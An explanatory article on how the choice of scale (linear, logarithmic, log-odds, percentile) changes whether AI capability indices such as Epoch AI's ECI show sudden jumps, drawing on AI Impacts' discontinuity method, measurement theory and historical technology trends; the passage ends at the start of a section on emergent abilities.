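# How the choice of scale affects judgments of sudden jumps in AI capability

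## What is a jump in an AI capability index, and how is its size measured?

A capability index gives each AI model a single number for how capable it is. The number can come from one benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) or from many. A single benchmark stops being useful for tracking progress once the best models get nearly everything right, which tends to happen quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way to put many benchmarks on one scale, so that models from different years get comparable numbers even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

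Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index's units are set by convention. Epoch AI assigns 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, and those two choices fix the scale for every other model. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, publishes a simpler measure, the Intelligence Index. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it is a weighted average of nine evaluations, in which knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each get a quarter of the weight.

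Most new models are not the best of their day. Those that are, in order of release, make up the frontier series of an index, and talk of smooth or sudden progress is nearly always about that series. Here is a stretch of the ECI's, from the data that Epoch AI used for an analysis in September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.51 |
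| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.61 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 |

The bottom two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They seem to mark a jump in capability, but whether they do, and how large it is, depends on what "jump" means and what a point of ECI represents.

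People who forecast AI have practical reasons to care whether progress is smooth or abrupt. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, argues that if advanced AI arrives in a large jump, it is more likely to come sooner than predicted, to shift power and to be dangerous. This also affects what is worth researching. Researchers can ask when the present trend will reach human level if progress is smooth, but it may be more useful to ask how to prepare, and what warning there would be, if progress is abrupt.

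### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 technological trends, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs. So that one measure would work for all of them, it measured the size of a jump by how many years earlier a record arrived than the old trend implied.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the procedure. Pick a metric and collect its record values over time. For each new record, look only at the data before it and decide whether the trend so far was linear (the same amount each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year). AI Impacts treats curves that do not bend upwards as linear, leans towards exponential in ambiguous cases, and does not generally search for better-fitting curves. Then work out the past rate, r. This is the average progress per year between the previous record and some earlier data point,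 not the slope of a line of best fit. The earlier point need not be the oldest one: if a trend was flat for decades and then steepened, the researcher may start counting at the bend. Divide the new step by r to turn it into years of progress, and subtract the years that actually passed:

D = (y_new − y_last) / r − Δt

Here D is the discontinuity in years, y_new and y_last are the new record and the one before it, and Δt is the time between them. In AI Impacts' example, the last record was 600 units, the metric had been rising by two units a year, and five years later a development took it to 800. The 200-unit step equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a D of 95 years.

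Because of the subtraction at the end, D is zero if a metric stands still for a century and then makes up the century's expected progress all at once, since the record arrived on the date the trend implied. For an exponential trend, the formula is the same except that the logarithm of y replaces y, and r becomes the average yearly rise in that logarithm. Choosing between a linear and an exponential trend therefore means choosing a scale.

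AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. "Substantial" covers both.

Applied to the table above, the formula gives fairly modest numbers. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet the frontier gained 3.81 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. The step to o1-mini, 6.64 points, is therefore worth 2.2 years, and it took 0.23 years to arrive, which makes D about 2.0 years. To count as even a moderate discontinuity, o1-mini would have needed a score of about 161. The frontier did not get there until April 2026. (AI Impacts set its thresholds with much longer histories in mind, and a jump of two years could matter a great deal in a field this fast.)

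The figure of 2.0 years is also less reliable than it looks. If the earlier trend starts at Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4, the past rate rises to 11.4 points a year and D falls to about four months. GPT-4's score is uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% interval for it runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130, the old rate might be anything from roughly zero to seven points a year. A very slow past rate can make even a small gain look like a large jump. Before GPT-4 Turbo was released in April 2024, the frontier had gained a third of a point in nearly a year. At that rate, GPT-4 Turbo's gain of 1.1 points yields a D of 3.2 years, more than o1-mini's.

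AI Impacts had the same problem with its historical data and addressed it by labeling some discontinuities "robust". When earlier points are sparse or do not fit any curve well, it is not surprising if a new point misses the researcher's best-guess line, since many other lines were possible. So a researcher looked at each discontinuity and judged by eye, without a formula, whether it was a clear departure from a well-established trend. Of the 88 substantial discontinuities that AI Impacts found, only 20 were robust. GPT-4 Turbo's 3.2 years would surely not qualify as robust. The two years for o1-mini are harder to judge because there are so few earlier records, all of them close together.

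### Three things that go by the name of "jump"

D measures how far a single record stands above the trend before it. People also use "jump" to mean a lasting change of slope, where progress is faster from some date on, even if no single model stands out. For example, Epoch AI's analysis found that the ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An analyst describes such a change by its breakpoint (the date at which the fitted trend bends) and its slope ratio (the later slope divided by the earlier one), which is about 2.3 here.

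A change of slope can produce a large total gain without any single large D. In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, which is 31.7 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the old rate of 3.0 points a year, that gain would have taken more than ten years, but it took less than two. No new record in that period beat the previous one by much more than two years of progress, even at the old rate. A jump and a change of slope can also occur together. Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the reasoning line starts in September 2024 almost five points above the other and rises more steeply.

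Here, "discontinuity" means D, a number of years. The mathematical sense of the word is of little help with AI progress. In mathematics, a function is discontinuous at a point if its values near that point do not approach its value there. A graph of the best score so far is a staircase, so it breaks at every record, including GPT-4 Turbo's 1.1-point gain. Joining the same records with straight lines gives a graph with no breaks, however steep it gets. A finite list of scores fits both graphs equally well.

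### What the numbers on a scale can mean

D compares one gap between scores with another, which makes sense only if the sizes of gaps on the index are meaningful. The standard vocabulary for discussing this comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). The paper suggests that there are several kinds of measurement, and that one can tell them apart by asking which changes to the numbers preserve the information in the scale.

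On an ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, only the order of the values has meaning. Any rescaling that keeps the order, called a monotone transformation, is therefore harmless, even if it changes the gaps between values. Examples include squaring positive scores and taking their logarithms.

On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts. The only rescalings allowed are linear (affine) ones, which replace each value y with a·y + b, where a is positive. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, uses a = 1.8 and b = 32. If a room warms from 10°C to 20°C and an oven from 20°C to 40°C, the oven's rise is twice the room's in Celsius (20 degrees and 10) and in Fahrenheit (36 degrees and 18). But 20°C is not "twice as hot" as 10°C. The same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees, and the ratio changes because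 the zero of each scale is a convention.

A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful. Its values can be converted only by multiplying them by a positive constant, as when changing feet to inches. Length is one example, and temperature measured from absolute zero is another.

D needs an interval scale but not a true zero, because it uses only differences. For the same reason, a linear rescaling leaves it unchanged, but a nonlinear monotone transformation can change it. Stevens's rule was that a statistic suits a scale if it survives the rescalings that the scale allows. The median item of a group stays the median under any monotone transformation, but an item at the mean is sure to stay there only if the transformation is linear, and the same limit applies to D.

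Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists use are ordinal, but that averaging scores on them still often leads to fruitful results, with an error that depends on how unequal the intervals are. A forecaster could defend D on an AI index in the same way, but would need good reasons to think that the intervals are not badly unequal.

### Re-expressing a measure and replacing it

Two quite different operations can change the size of a jump, and it is easy to run them together.

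Re-expressing a measure means putting the same scores through a formula. For example, the neural network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest in labelling pictures with 16.4% of its labels wrong, when no earlier entry had got below 25%. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by AI Impacts, puts AlexNet's lead at 3 years of earlier progress using the error rate, 4 years using the logarithm of the error rate, and 6 years using one divided by the error rate. The contest results and the ranking of the entrants are the same in all three cases.

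Replacing a measure means measuring something else. AI Impacts lists several possible metrics for improvement in a cotton gin, including the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, and the number of injuries. No formula converts injuries into dollars, and a jump in one metric need not be a jump in another.

Publishers often replace AI indices with new versions, usually under the same name. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a...*, the top models scored at most 50 points on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 73 on the previous version. The scores fell because the tests had changed. For version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that the best models had saturated and added two new ones. A chart that combined scores from different versions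 would show a jump or a collapse even if the models' capabilities had not changed.

A measure has only been re-expressed if each new score can be computed from the old score alone and the models keep their order. If two models with the same old score can get different new scores, the measure has been replaced. Transforming the parts of an index before averaging them is therefore a replacement, even though it involves no new tests. Suppose one model scores 50% and 98% on two benchmarks and another scores 75% on both. The second model has the higher average, 75% against 74%. If each score p is first converted to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), the first model has the higher average, 1.95 against 1.10. No increasing transformation of the original averages could reverse the order in this way.

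Replacing a measure leaves traces, such as a new version number or a new list of tests. Choosing a scale for a single measure is harder, because the possible scales all rank the models in the same order. For temperature, Stevens notes that equal volumes of expansion mark off equal intervals, which gave a way to choose. General capability has no agreed equivalent, and so no agreed unit. Epoch AI says that a gain of 10 points on the ECI should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. If that relationship held throughout, going from one-hour to two-hour tasks and going from 16-hour to 32-hour tasks would be equal steps in ECI points, but the later step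 would be sixteen times as large in hours. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure supplies the missing unit. Without one, two forecasters can agree on every score and release date and still disagree about whether there was a jump.

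## Which rescalings leave the size of a jump unchanged?

Two forecasters must get the same D for every model if one's index is a linear rescaling of the other's, so that every score y becomes a·y + b.

To see why, write the past rate out in full. Suppose the earlier trend runs from a record y₀ to the last record y_last over T years. Then r = (y_last − y₀)/T, and the formula for D becomes

D = T · (y_new − y_last) / (y_last − y₀) − Δt

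On the new scale, the latest step is (a·y_new + b) − (a·y_last + b), which equals a·(y_new − y_last). The b cancels because both records contain it. Likewise, the past gain becomes a·(y_last − y₀). The a then cancels because it is in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. The dates do not change, so D stays the same.

In the 95-year example from AI Impacts, multiplying every value by 1.8 and adding 32 changes the records from 600 and 800 units to 1,112 and 1,472, and the yearly rise from 2 to 3.6. The step is then 360 units, which is still 100 years of progress, and D is still 95 years. The multiplier a cancels even if it is negative. Accuracy is 100% minus the error rate, so AlexNet's lead of three years in error rate is also a lead of three years in accuracy.

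The proof works because a linear rescaling preserves the ratio of one difference to another, as it did for the room and the oven. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call a numerical statement meaningful only if it stays true, or stays false, under every rescaling the scale allows.

If the ECI is an interval scale, it is meaningful to say that o1-mini arrived two years early, but not that o1 scored 10% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, o1's lead would have been 42%.

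Other common measures of a jump behave like D under a linear rescaling. The slope of every fitted line is multiplied by a, so the ratio of a later slope to an earlier one stays the same. The fitted breakpoint doesn't change either, because it is the date that minimizes the sum of the squared distances between the records and the lines, and rescaling multiplies every squared distance by a².

Some analysts measure jumps in standard deviations instead of years. They fit a line to the earlier records, calculate the standard deviation of those records around it, and divide the new record's distance above the line by that standard deviation. Multiplying every score by a factor of a multiplies both the distance and the standard deviation by a, so the size of the jump is unchanged.

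### Why nothing but a linear rescaling will do

Conversely, any rescaling f that keeps the order of the scores and leaves D unchanged for every possible series of records must be linear.

Since f does not affect the dates, it can only preserve D by preserving the fraction (y_new − y_last)/(y_last − y₀). Pick any two scores p and q, with p below q, and let a third score y vary. If y is above q, treat p, q and y as three successive records. Preserving the fraction means that

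(f(y) − f(q)) / (f(q) − f(p)) = (y − q) / (q − p)

Everything here except y and f(y) is a fixed number, so solving for f(y) gives a straight line:

f(y) = f(q) + a·(y − q), where a = (f(q) − f(p)) / (q − p)

If y lies between p and q, or below p, the same argument works once the three scores are put in increasing order, and it gives the same line. The proof does not require f to be smooth or to have a simple formula. The argument also covers slope ratios, because the two slopes in a series of three records are the two differences, each divided by the time it took.

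A rescaling can change the size of a jump even if it preserves which gaps are larger than which others. Suppes and Zinnes give an example that turns 1, 2, 4 and 8 into 1, 2, 5 and 15. Every comparison between two gaps comes out the same before and after. But if those are four records set a year apart, and the past rate is the average over the first two years, the last record has a D of 1.7 years on the original scale and 4 years on the new one.

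The converse is about every possible series, and a nonlinear rescaling may barely change the size of a jump in a particular one. If the rescaling's steepest slope over the range of scores in use is k times its shallowest, the number of years of progress in a step (D before subtracting the time that passed) can change by a factor of at most k. This follows from the mean value theorem, which says that the average slope of a smooth curve between two points equals its actual slope somewhere between them. For example, the slope of the logarithm varies by only about 8% between GPT-4's ECI score of 126.19 and o1-mini's 136.64, so taking logarithms of scores in that range can change the years of progress by at most about 8%.

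### Exponential trends follow a different rule

For an exponential trend, the formula applies to ln y instead of y:

D = ln(y_new / y_last) / g − Δt

where g is the average yearly rise in ln y. Everything proved above therefore carries over to the logarithm. D is unchanged if and only if ln y undergoes a linear rescaling, which means that y itself becomes c·y^p for some constants c and p. Changing the unit is still harmless. So is squaring every value, or taking its square root, because that multiplies every logarithm by the same number. Reciprocals are harmless too. The average speed of an ocean crossing is its distance divided by the time taken, so on an exponential trend a record crossing has the same D in knots as in hours.

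Adding a constant to every score changes D when the trend is treated as exponential. If we treat the ECI frontier this way, starting the trend at GPT-4 as before, o1-mini's D is 1.9 years. Subtracting 100 from every score lowers it to 1.6 years, and subtracting 120 lowers it to 1.1 years. The linear formula gives 2.0 years in all three cases. The two formulas nearly agree on the published scores because those scores are far from zero, where the logarithm is almost straight. An exponential D therefore requires a true zero, or some other reason to care about percentage changes. Stevens similarly remarked that logarithms are proper only for ratio scales.

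AI Impacts could use exponential trends for much of its data because tons and miles per hour have true zeros. The ECI's zero is set by convention, so a D calculated from an exponential trend in ECI scores would depend partly on where that zero was set.

### How much the trend's shape can matter

Linear and exponential trends allow different rescalings, so the choice between them can change D a great deal. AI Impacts left that choice to its researchers' judgment.

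Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an investigation separate from the main AI Impacts project, includes the record time for travelling around the world. Sempere calculated D twice for each big improvement, once on the time itself and once on its logarithm, so that every halving counts equally:

| Year | What changed | D using time (years) | D using log of time (years) |
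|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | Later voyagers followed the first two expeditions | 203 | 240 |
| 1870 | Liners and trains | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931 | Aircraft | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight | 1 | 27.5 |

By the ten-year standard, Gagarin's flight is not a discontinuity on a linear scale, where each hour saved counts the same, but it is a clear one on a logarithmic scale, where each halving of travel time does. There is a decent argument for the logarithmic scale here since, as Sempere points out, a straight line through the travel times would eventually predict negative ones.

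The SS Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was by far the largest ship yet built. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the largest ships of the Royal Navy and finds a discontinuity of 416 years in tonnage on an exponential trend. But the tonnage of the navy's largest ships had grown faster than exponentially, and one divided by the cube of tonnage had been falling in a fairly straight line. On that scale, the Great Eastern's D is 11 years, and the navy's ships produce no discontinuities, though they produced eleven of between ten and a hundred years on the exponential trend.

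The Great Eastern's lead of 11 years was close to the maximum possible for a ship launched in 1858. The straight line reaches zero in about 1869, and zero corresponds to a ship of infinite size, so even an infinitely large ship would have been only about 11 years early. The 11-year figure is therefore not evidence that the Great Eastern was fairly ordinary. AI Impacts had no explanation for why ship size should follow such a curve, and the trend had to break down soon. Still, the curve fitted the past well, and a researcher in 1858 would have had trouble ruling it out from the data alone.

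Sempere's own figure of 41 years for the Great Eastern instead measures how long it took for a longer ship to appear, in 1899. The figure would be the same in metres, logarithms, reciprocal cubes or any other monotone transformation of length, because it uses only dates and the order of the lengths. However, nobody could have known it before 1899, and it depends on whether later shipbuilders wanted larger ships as well as whether they could build them.

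Choosing the shape of the trend involves empirical assumptions as well as presentation. Louis Narens (1981) notes that anyone who assumes a particular type of scale for a variable implicitly makes such assumptions about it. A forecaster who fits a straight line to an index and reports a D assumes that a point gained at the top of the index is as much progress as one gained at the bottom.

### Rescaling the parts of an average

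The protection for linear rescalings covers only the finished index. It does not extend to the scores that go into it.

Suppose an index is the plain average of benchmarks A and B, and each year one new model sets the record on both. Progress on A is perfectly steady, while progress on B is slow until the last model, which gains five points.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | D of last record |
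|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark A | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 0 years |
| Benchmark B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 4 years |
| Average | 11 | 16.5 | 22 | 29.5 | 0.4 years |
| Average, B multiplied by 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 2 years |
| Average, A multiplied by 10 | 101 | 151.5 | 202 | 254.5 | 0.04 years |

Multiplying B by ten is a linear rescaling of B, so B's own D stays at four years. But it also gives B ten times its old weight in the average, and the average, which barely had a jump before, now has one of two years. Multiplying A by ten instead makes the jump in the average almost disappear. With real data the effect can be worse, because changing the weights can also change which models hold the record.

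The arithmetic behind the table is simple. Let s be a benchmark's latest step, r its past yearly rise and w its weight in the index. The latest step of the index is then worth

(w_A·s_A + w_B·s_B) / (w_A·r_A + w_B·r_B)

years of progress. If both benchmarks had been rising, this is an average of s_A/r_A and s_B/r_B, the years of progress on each, in which each counts in proportion to w·r. So what matters is how much each benchmark had been contributing to the *rise* of the index. In the plain average, A supplied ten-elevenths of the past rise, and its steadiness therefore dominates the result.

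This is slightly awkward for indices such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives each of four categories a quarter of the weight. A category whose scores had barely been moving has much less than a quarter of the influence on D, even if the breakthrough happened there, while one whose scores had been climbing quickly has more.

Adding a constant to every model's score on one benchmark, by contrast, shifts all the averages equally, so the differences between them don't change. Suppes and Zinnes make the same distinction in discussing whether one may add a person's weight to their height. Suppose the sum is the same for everyone in a group. It would still be the same for everyone after adding a constant to all the weights or all the heights, but generally not after changing the units of weight and height separately. Anyone building an AI index therefore has to decide how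 many points on one benchmark are worth a point on another, and using a plain average of percentages is one such decision.

### Particle accelerators and land speed records

Two of AI Impacts' case studies show these rules at work in real data, though neither investigation set out to test them.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2020) calculates three metrics from one standard chart of accelerator performance: the energy of the accelerated particles, the centre-of-mass energy (the energy available in a collision), and the Lorentz factor (the amount by which time slows for a particle at a given speed). It models each as a single exponential trend and finds no discontinuity of more than ten years in any of them.

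The mathematics largely guarantees that the three metrics will agree, so they should not be counted as three separate confirmations that progress was smooth. For one kind of particle moving at nearly the speed of light, the Lorentz factor is proportional to the energy. If the beam hits a stationary target, the centre-of-mass energy grows roughly as the square root of the particle energy. Both relationships have the form c·y^p, which leaves an exponential D unchanged. But they do not hold across all machines. When two equal beams collide head-on, the centre-of-mass energy is proportional to the particle energy, and an electron has about 1,800 times the Lorentz factor of a proton with the same energy. The data included both light and heavy particles, so a change in the type of machine could have produced a jump in one metric and not in another. The finding that there was no jump above ten years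 is therefore somewhat informative.

With linear trends, the metrics could easily have disagreed. Suppose centre-of-mass energy doubles every ten years, so the records are 1, 2 and 4. A linear trend through the first two records gives the last one a D of 10 years. The energy needed to get the same collisions with a stationary target grows as the square of centre-of-mass energy, so those records are 1, 4 and 16, and the last has a linear D of 30 years. With an exponential trend, D is zero for both metrics.

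In the land speed record, D changes with the trend line fitted to the data, even though the scale stays fixed at miles per hour. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no discontinuity of more than ten years when it fits one straight line to the whole history. When it divides the history into several straight stretches, it finds four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, all by turbojet-powered vehicles.

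For example, in October 1964 Art Arfons set a land speed record of 434 mph in a jet car, three days after another jet car had reached 413. Just before the jets, the record had been rising by about 1.8 mph a year, and at that rate the gain of 21 mph equals nearly 12 years of progress. At the average rate since the first record in 1898, about 5.7 mph a year, it equals less than four years. Both averages are correct, and they differ because the record rose quickly early in the century and then nearly stalled.

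AI Impacts' rules also determine when a fast new trend stops producing discontinuities. After one surprising record the researchers keep the old rate, but after two in a row they generally start a new, faster trend. Around the arrival of the jets, the rate rose from 1.8 to 164 mph a year. At the new rate, even a gain of 50 mph equals only about four months of progress. The underlying change was in the slope, and the number of discontinuities counted depends on how soon the researchers treat the new slope as normal.

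The proof that linear rescalings don't change D assumes that everyone measures the past rate over the same period. Two people who use the same ECI scale can still get different values of D if they measure that rate over different periods. For o1-mini, D was two years or four months, depending on the start date chosen for the earlier trend.

### Comparing AI with the historical record

AI Impacts' broader findings are the obvious source of a base rate for jumps in AI. It studied 38 trends and found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 20 of them, and at least one of a century or more in 15. Twelve trends (32%) contained a discontinuity that was both robust and a century or more in size. Only ten events produced these large, robust discontinuities, among them the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons.

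These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts describes the figures as a loose upper bound. Trends in product features, such as ship size or building height, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.3 for trends in metrics closer to a product's main purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. Only two of the trends concerned AI, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image labelling, and neither contained a discontinuity of ten years.

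The shape of the trend seems to matter for the base rate too. According to Katja Grace (2020), one of the project's researchers, all ten trends that had looked linear at some times and exponential at others contained discontinuities, while the 20 that had looked consistently linear or consistently exponential were about half as likely to contain one. Perhaps jumps make a trend hard to classify, or perhaps a badly fitting curve makes ordinary progress look like a jump, as may have happened with the navy's ships. The counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Grace expected further work to change many details but not the broad outlines, and one of AI Impacts' overall figures supports that. Large, robust discontinuities supplied 14% of the progress in an average trend, or 16% if progress is counted in logarithms, so the choice of scale can have little effect on an average over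 many trends even when it transforms an individual case.

Anyone applying these base rates to AI should at least calculate D the same way, which is not fully possible with the ECI. AI Impacts leans towards exponential trends in ambiguous cases, but an exponential D on the ECI depends on the scale's arbitrary zero. A linear D avoids that problem, but many of the historical cases it would be compared with use exponential trends.

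It is also unclear whether to use a rate per record or a rate per year. AI Impacts found that large, robust discontinuities made up 1.4% of new records, and that the average trend had 0.001 of them per year. The ECI frontier from GPT-4 to o1 contains six new records in 1.76 years. One would expect 0.08 such discontinuities in that stretch using the rate per record, but only 0.002, almost fifty times fewer, using the rate per year. The rate per record is likely too high for AI, because AI companies release models every few months, which divides the same progress into many small records. The rate per year is likely too low, because some of the historical trends include thousands of years in which very little happened.

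## How can the same scores look smooth on one scale and abrupt on another?

Suppose the best scores on a benchmark in five successive years are 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 60%. On an ordinary chart, the last score is far above the others. The table shows these scores on six scales, with D for the last score. The past rate in each row is the average over the first three years.

| Scale | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | D of last record |
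|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score (%) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 60 | 21.3 years |
| Logarithm of raw score | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 4.09 | 1.9 years |
| Log-odds | −4.60 | −3.89 | −3.18 | −2.44 | 0.41 | 3.0 years |
| Probit | −2.33 | −2.05 | −1.75 | −1.41 | 0.25 | 4.4 years |
| −ln(1−p) | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.083 | 0.916 | 33 years |
| Rank among records | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 years |

The probit of a score p is the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a fraction p of the area under a bell curve lies below that point. The scale −ln(1−p) is the logarithm of the error rate with its sign reversed, so each halving of the error rate adds the same amount. Rank is the number of records so far.

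Here is the working for four of the rows:

- Raw score: the past rate is (8 − 1)/3 = 2.33 points a year. The last step is 52 points, or 22.3 years of progress, and it took one year, so D = 21.3.
- Logarithm: the past rate is (2.079 − 0)/3 = 0.693 a year, which is one doubling. The last step is 4.094 − 2.079 = 2.015, or 2.9 doublings, so D = 1.9.
- Log-odds: the past rate is (−2.442 + 4.595)/3 = 0.718 a year. The last step is 0.405 + 2.442 = 2.847, or 4.0 years of progress, so D = 3.0.
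- −ln(1−p): the past rate is (0.0834 − 0.0101)/3 = 0.0244 a year. The last step is 0.9163 − 0.0834 = 0.8329, or 34 years of progress, so D = 33.

By AI Impacts' ten-year standard, the last score is a discontinuity on two of the six scales. As with AlexNet, accuracy and error rate give the same D without logarithms. But taking the logarithm of accuracy gives 1.9 years, while taking the logarithm of the error rate gives 33, and an analyst could accurately describe either as using a log scale.

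### Which way the scale bends

Rescaling the scores multiplies the years of progress in a step by the rescaling's average slope over that step, divided by its average slope over the earlier stretch. The logarithm rises by 2.079 between scores of 1 and 8, or 0.297 per point, and by 2.015 between 8 and 60, or 0.039 per point. The ratio is 0.13, so taking logarithms reduces the step from 22.3 years of progress to 2.9.

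A transformation that gets steeper as scores rise enlarges later steps relative to earlier ones, and one that gets flatter shrinks them. If a transformation keeps getting steeper, its average slope over the new step must be greater than its average slope over the lower scores, so the ratio of the new slope to the earlier one is above one. If it keeps getting flatter, the ratio is below one.

The log-odds and probit curves get flatter as scores rise towards 50% and steeper after that, so they shrink jumps near the bottom of a benchmark and enlarge jumps near the top, relative to the earlier trend. If yearly scores are 70%, 80%, 90% and 99%, the last record is 0.1 years late on raw scores (D = −0.1) but 2.6 years early on log-odds.

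The statistician John Tukey arranged common transformations in a "ladder", as Scott explains in *Tukey's Ladder of Powers*. Each rung raises the scores to a different power. The logarithm takes the place of the power zero, and negative powers get a minus sign so that the order of the scores stays the same. Going up the ladder bends the scale upward, and the D of the 60% score grows accordingly:

| Power | −1 | −0.5 | 0 (logarithm) | 0.5 | 1 (raw score) | 2 |
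|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D of last record (years) | −0.6 | 0.04 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.3 | 167 |

So a fairly ordinary formula, minus one over the square root of the score, almost removes the jump. But the first four scores no longer lie on a straight line. Their yearly gains are 0.29, 0.21 and 0.15, and the last gain is 0.22, so on this scale progress slows down and then speeds up again.

Analysts usually pick the rung that makes the data straightest. The logarithm does this almost perfectly for the population of the United States from 1670 to 1860, which grew by about 35% a decade. For New York State from 1790 to 1960, Scott finds that the best power is 0.41. In the invented series, the logarithm makes the first four scores exactly straight, which supports the figure of 1.9 years. However, a scale that straightens past data may not straighten later data. If the early American trend had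 continued, the country would have had more than two billion people in 2000.

Psychologists ran into the same problem decades ago. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined a memory experiment with two conditions, in which people tried to recall something after 5 seconds or after 20. The chance of a correct answer fell further between the two tests in one condition. Whether the stored memory also faded faster in that condition depends on the curve that connects its quality to the chance of a correct answer. Loftus drew three curves that all flattened towards the top. With one of them, forgetting was faster in that condition, with another it was equally fast in both, and with the third it was slower. The conclusion therefore depended on how much the curve bent as well as the direction of the bend.

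### Any rising series can be made straight

Logarithms, log-odds and the power transformations on Tukey's ladder are familiar ways to rescale scores. If any monotone transformation is allowed, we can always find one that turns a given finite series of rising scores into a straight line.

To prove it, call the records y₁ < y₂ < … < yₙ and their dates t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ. We choose a transformation f that turns each record into its date, so f(yᵢ) = tᵢ. We join these points with straight lines and extend the first and last lines outwards. The scores and dates both rise, so f rises everywhere and keeps the order of all possible scores. On the new scale, the index gains one unit a year, and D is zero for every record. The rank row in the first table is an example, because the records there are a year apart. A smooth rising curve through the same points would also work.

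The same construction can produce a jump of any size. Suppose we choose a record with at least two others before it and add a constant C to the new values of that record and every later one, which leaves the order unchanged. The past rate is one unit a year, and the chosen step is now C units larger than the number of years it took, so D is exactly C. With C = 1,000, we can turn either the step from 8% to 60% or the step from 2% to 4% into a jump of a thousand years.

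These scales are useless for forecasting the next model's score, because the transformation is a list of release dates drawn up after the scores came in. It also works for only one series at a time. Suppose one company's yearly scores are 10, 20 and 30, and another's are 10, 15 and 30. To make the first series straight, a scale must put 20 halfway between 10 and 30. To make the second straight, it must put 15 halfway. No scale can do both and still keep 15 below 20.

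The scores must also rise for a change of scale to produce an apparent jump. Rescaling can turn a tiny gain into a large one, but equal scores stay equal on every scale. This limit matters for some of the most disputed evidence about AI.

### Percentiles and pass marks

Percentiles are a common way to compare AI systems with people. A system at the 84th percentile does better than 84% of the comparison group. If human ability at a task follows a bell curve, percentiles can make steady progress look like a jump.

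Suppose an AI system starts three standard deviations below the human average and gains one standard deviation every year. Over four years, its percentile goes from 0.1 to 2.3, 16, 50 and 84. The step from 16 to 50 looks like a breakthrough. It is a gain of 34 points, when the past rate was about 7.9 points a year, so D is 3.3 years. The step before it, from 2.3 to 16, has an even larger D of 5.4 years, although that figure depends on a past trend of only one year. Progress then seems to slow, because another year of the same improvement takes the system only from the 84th percentile to the 98th, about four months behind the past trend.

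This happens because people are bunched around the average. An AI system that improves by one standard deviation overtakes about 2% of people near the bottom and 34% in the middle. The probit transformation exactly reverses this effect by turning each percentile back into a number of standard deviations.

A pass mark has much the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a benchmark as having a hidden continuous score for each model but reporting only how often that score is above a pass mark. If the hidden score follows a bell curve across questions, and its average starts three standard deviations below the pass mark and rises by one each year, the pass rates are 0.1%, 2.3%, 16%, 50% and 84%, the same five numbers as before.

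### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about sudden jumps concerned "emergent abilities". Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their charts plotted performance against model size or training compute instead of time, but the question was the same. On some tasks, performance stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply.

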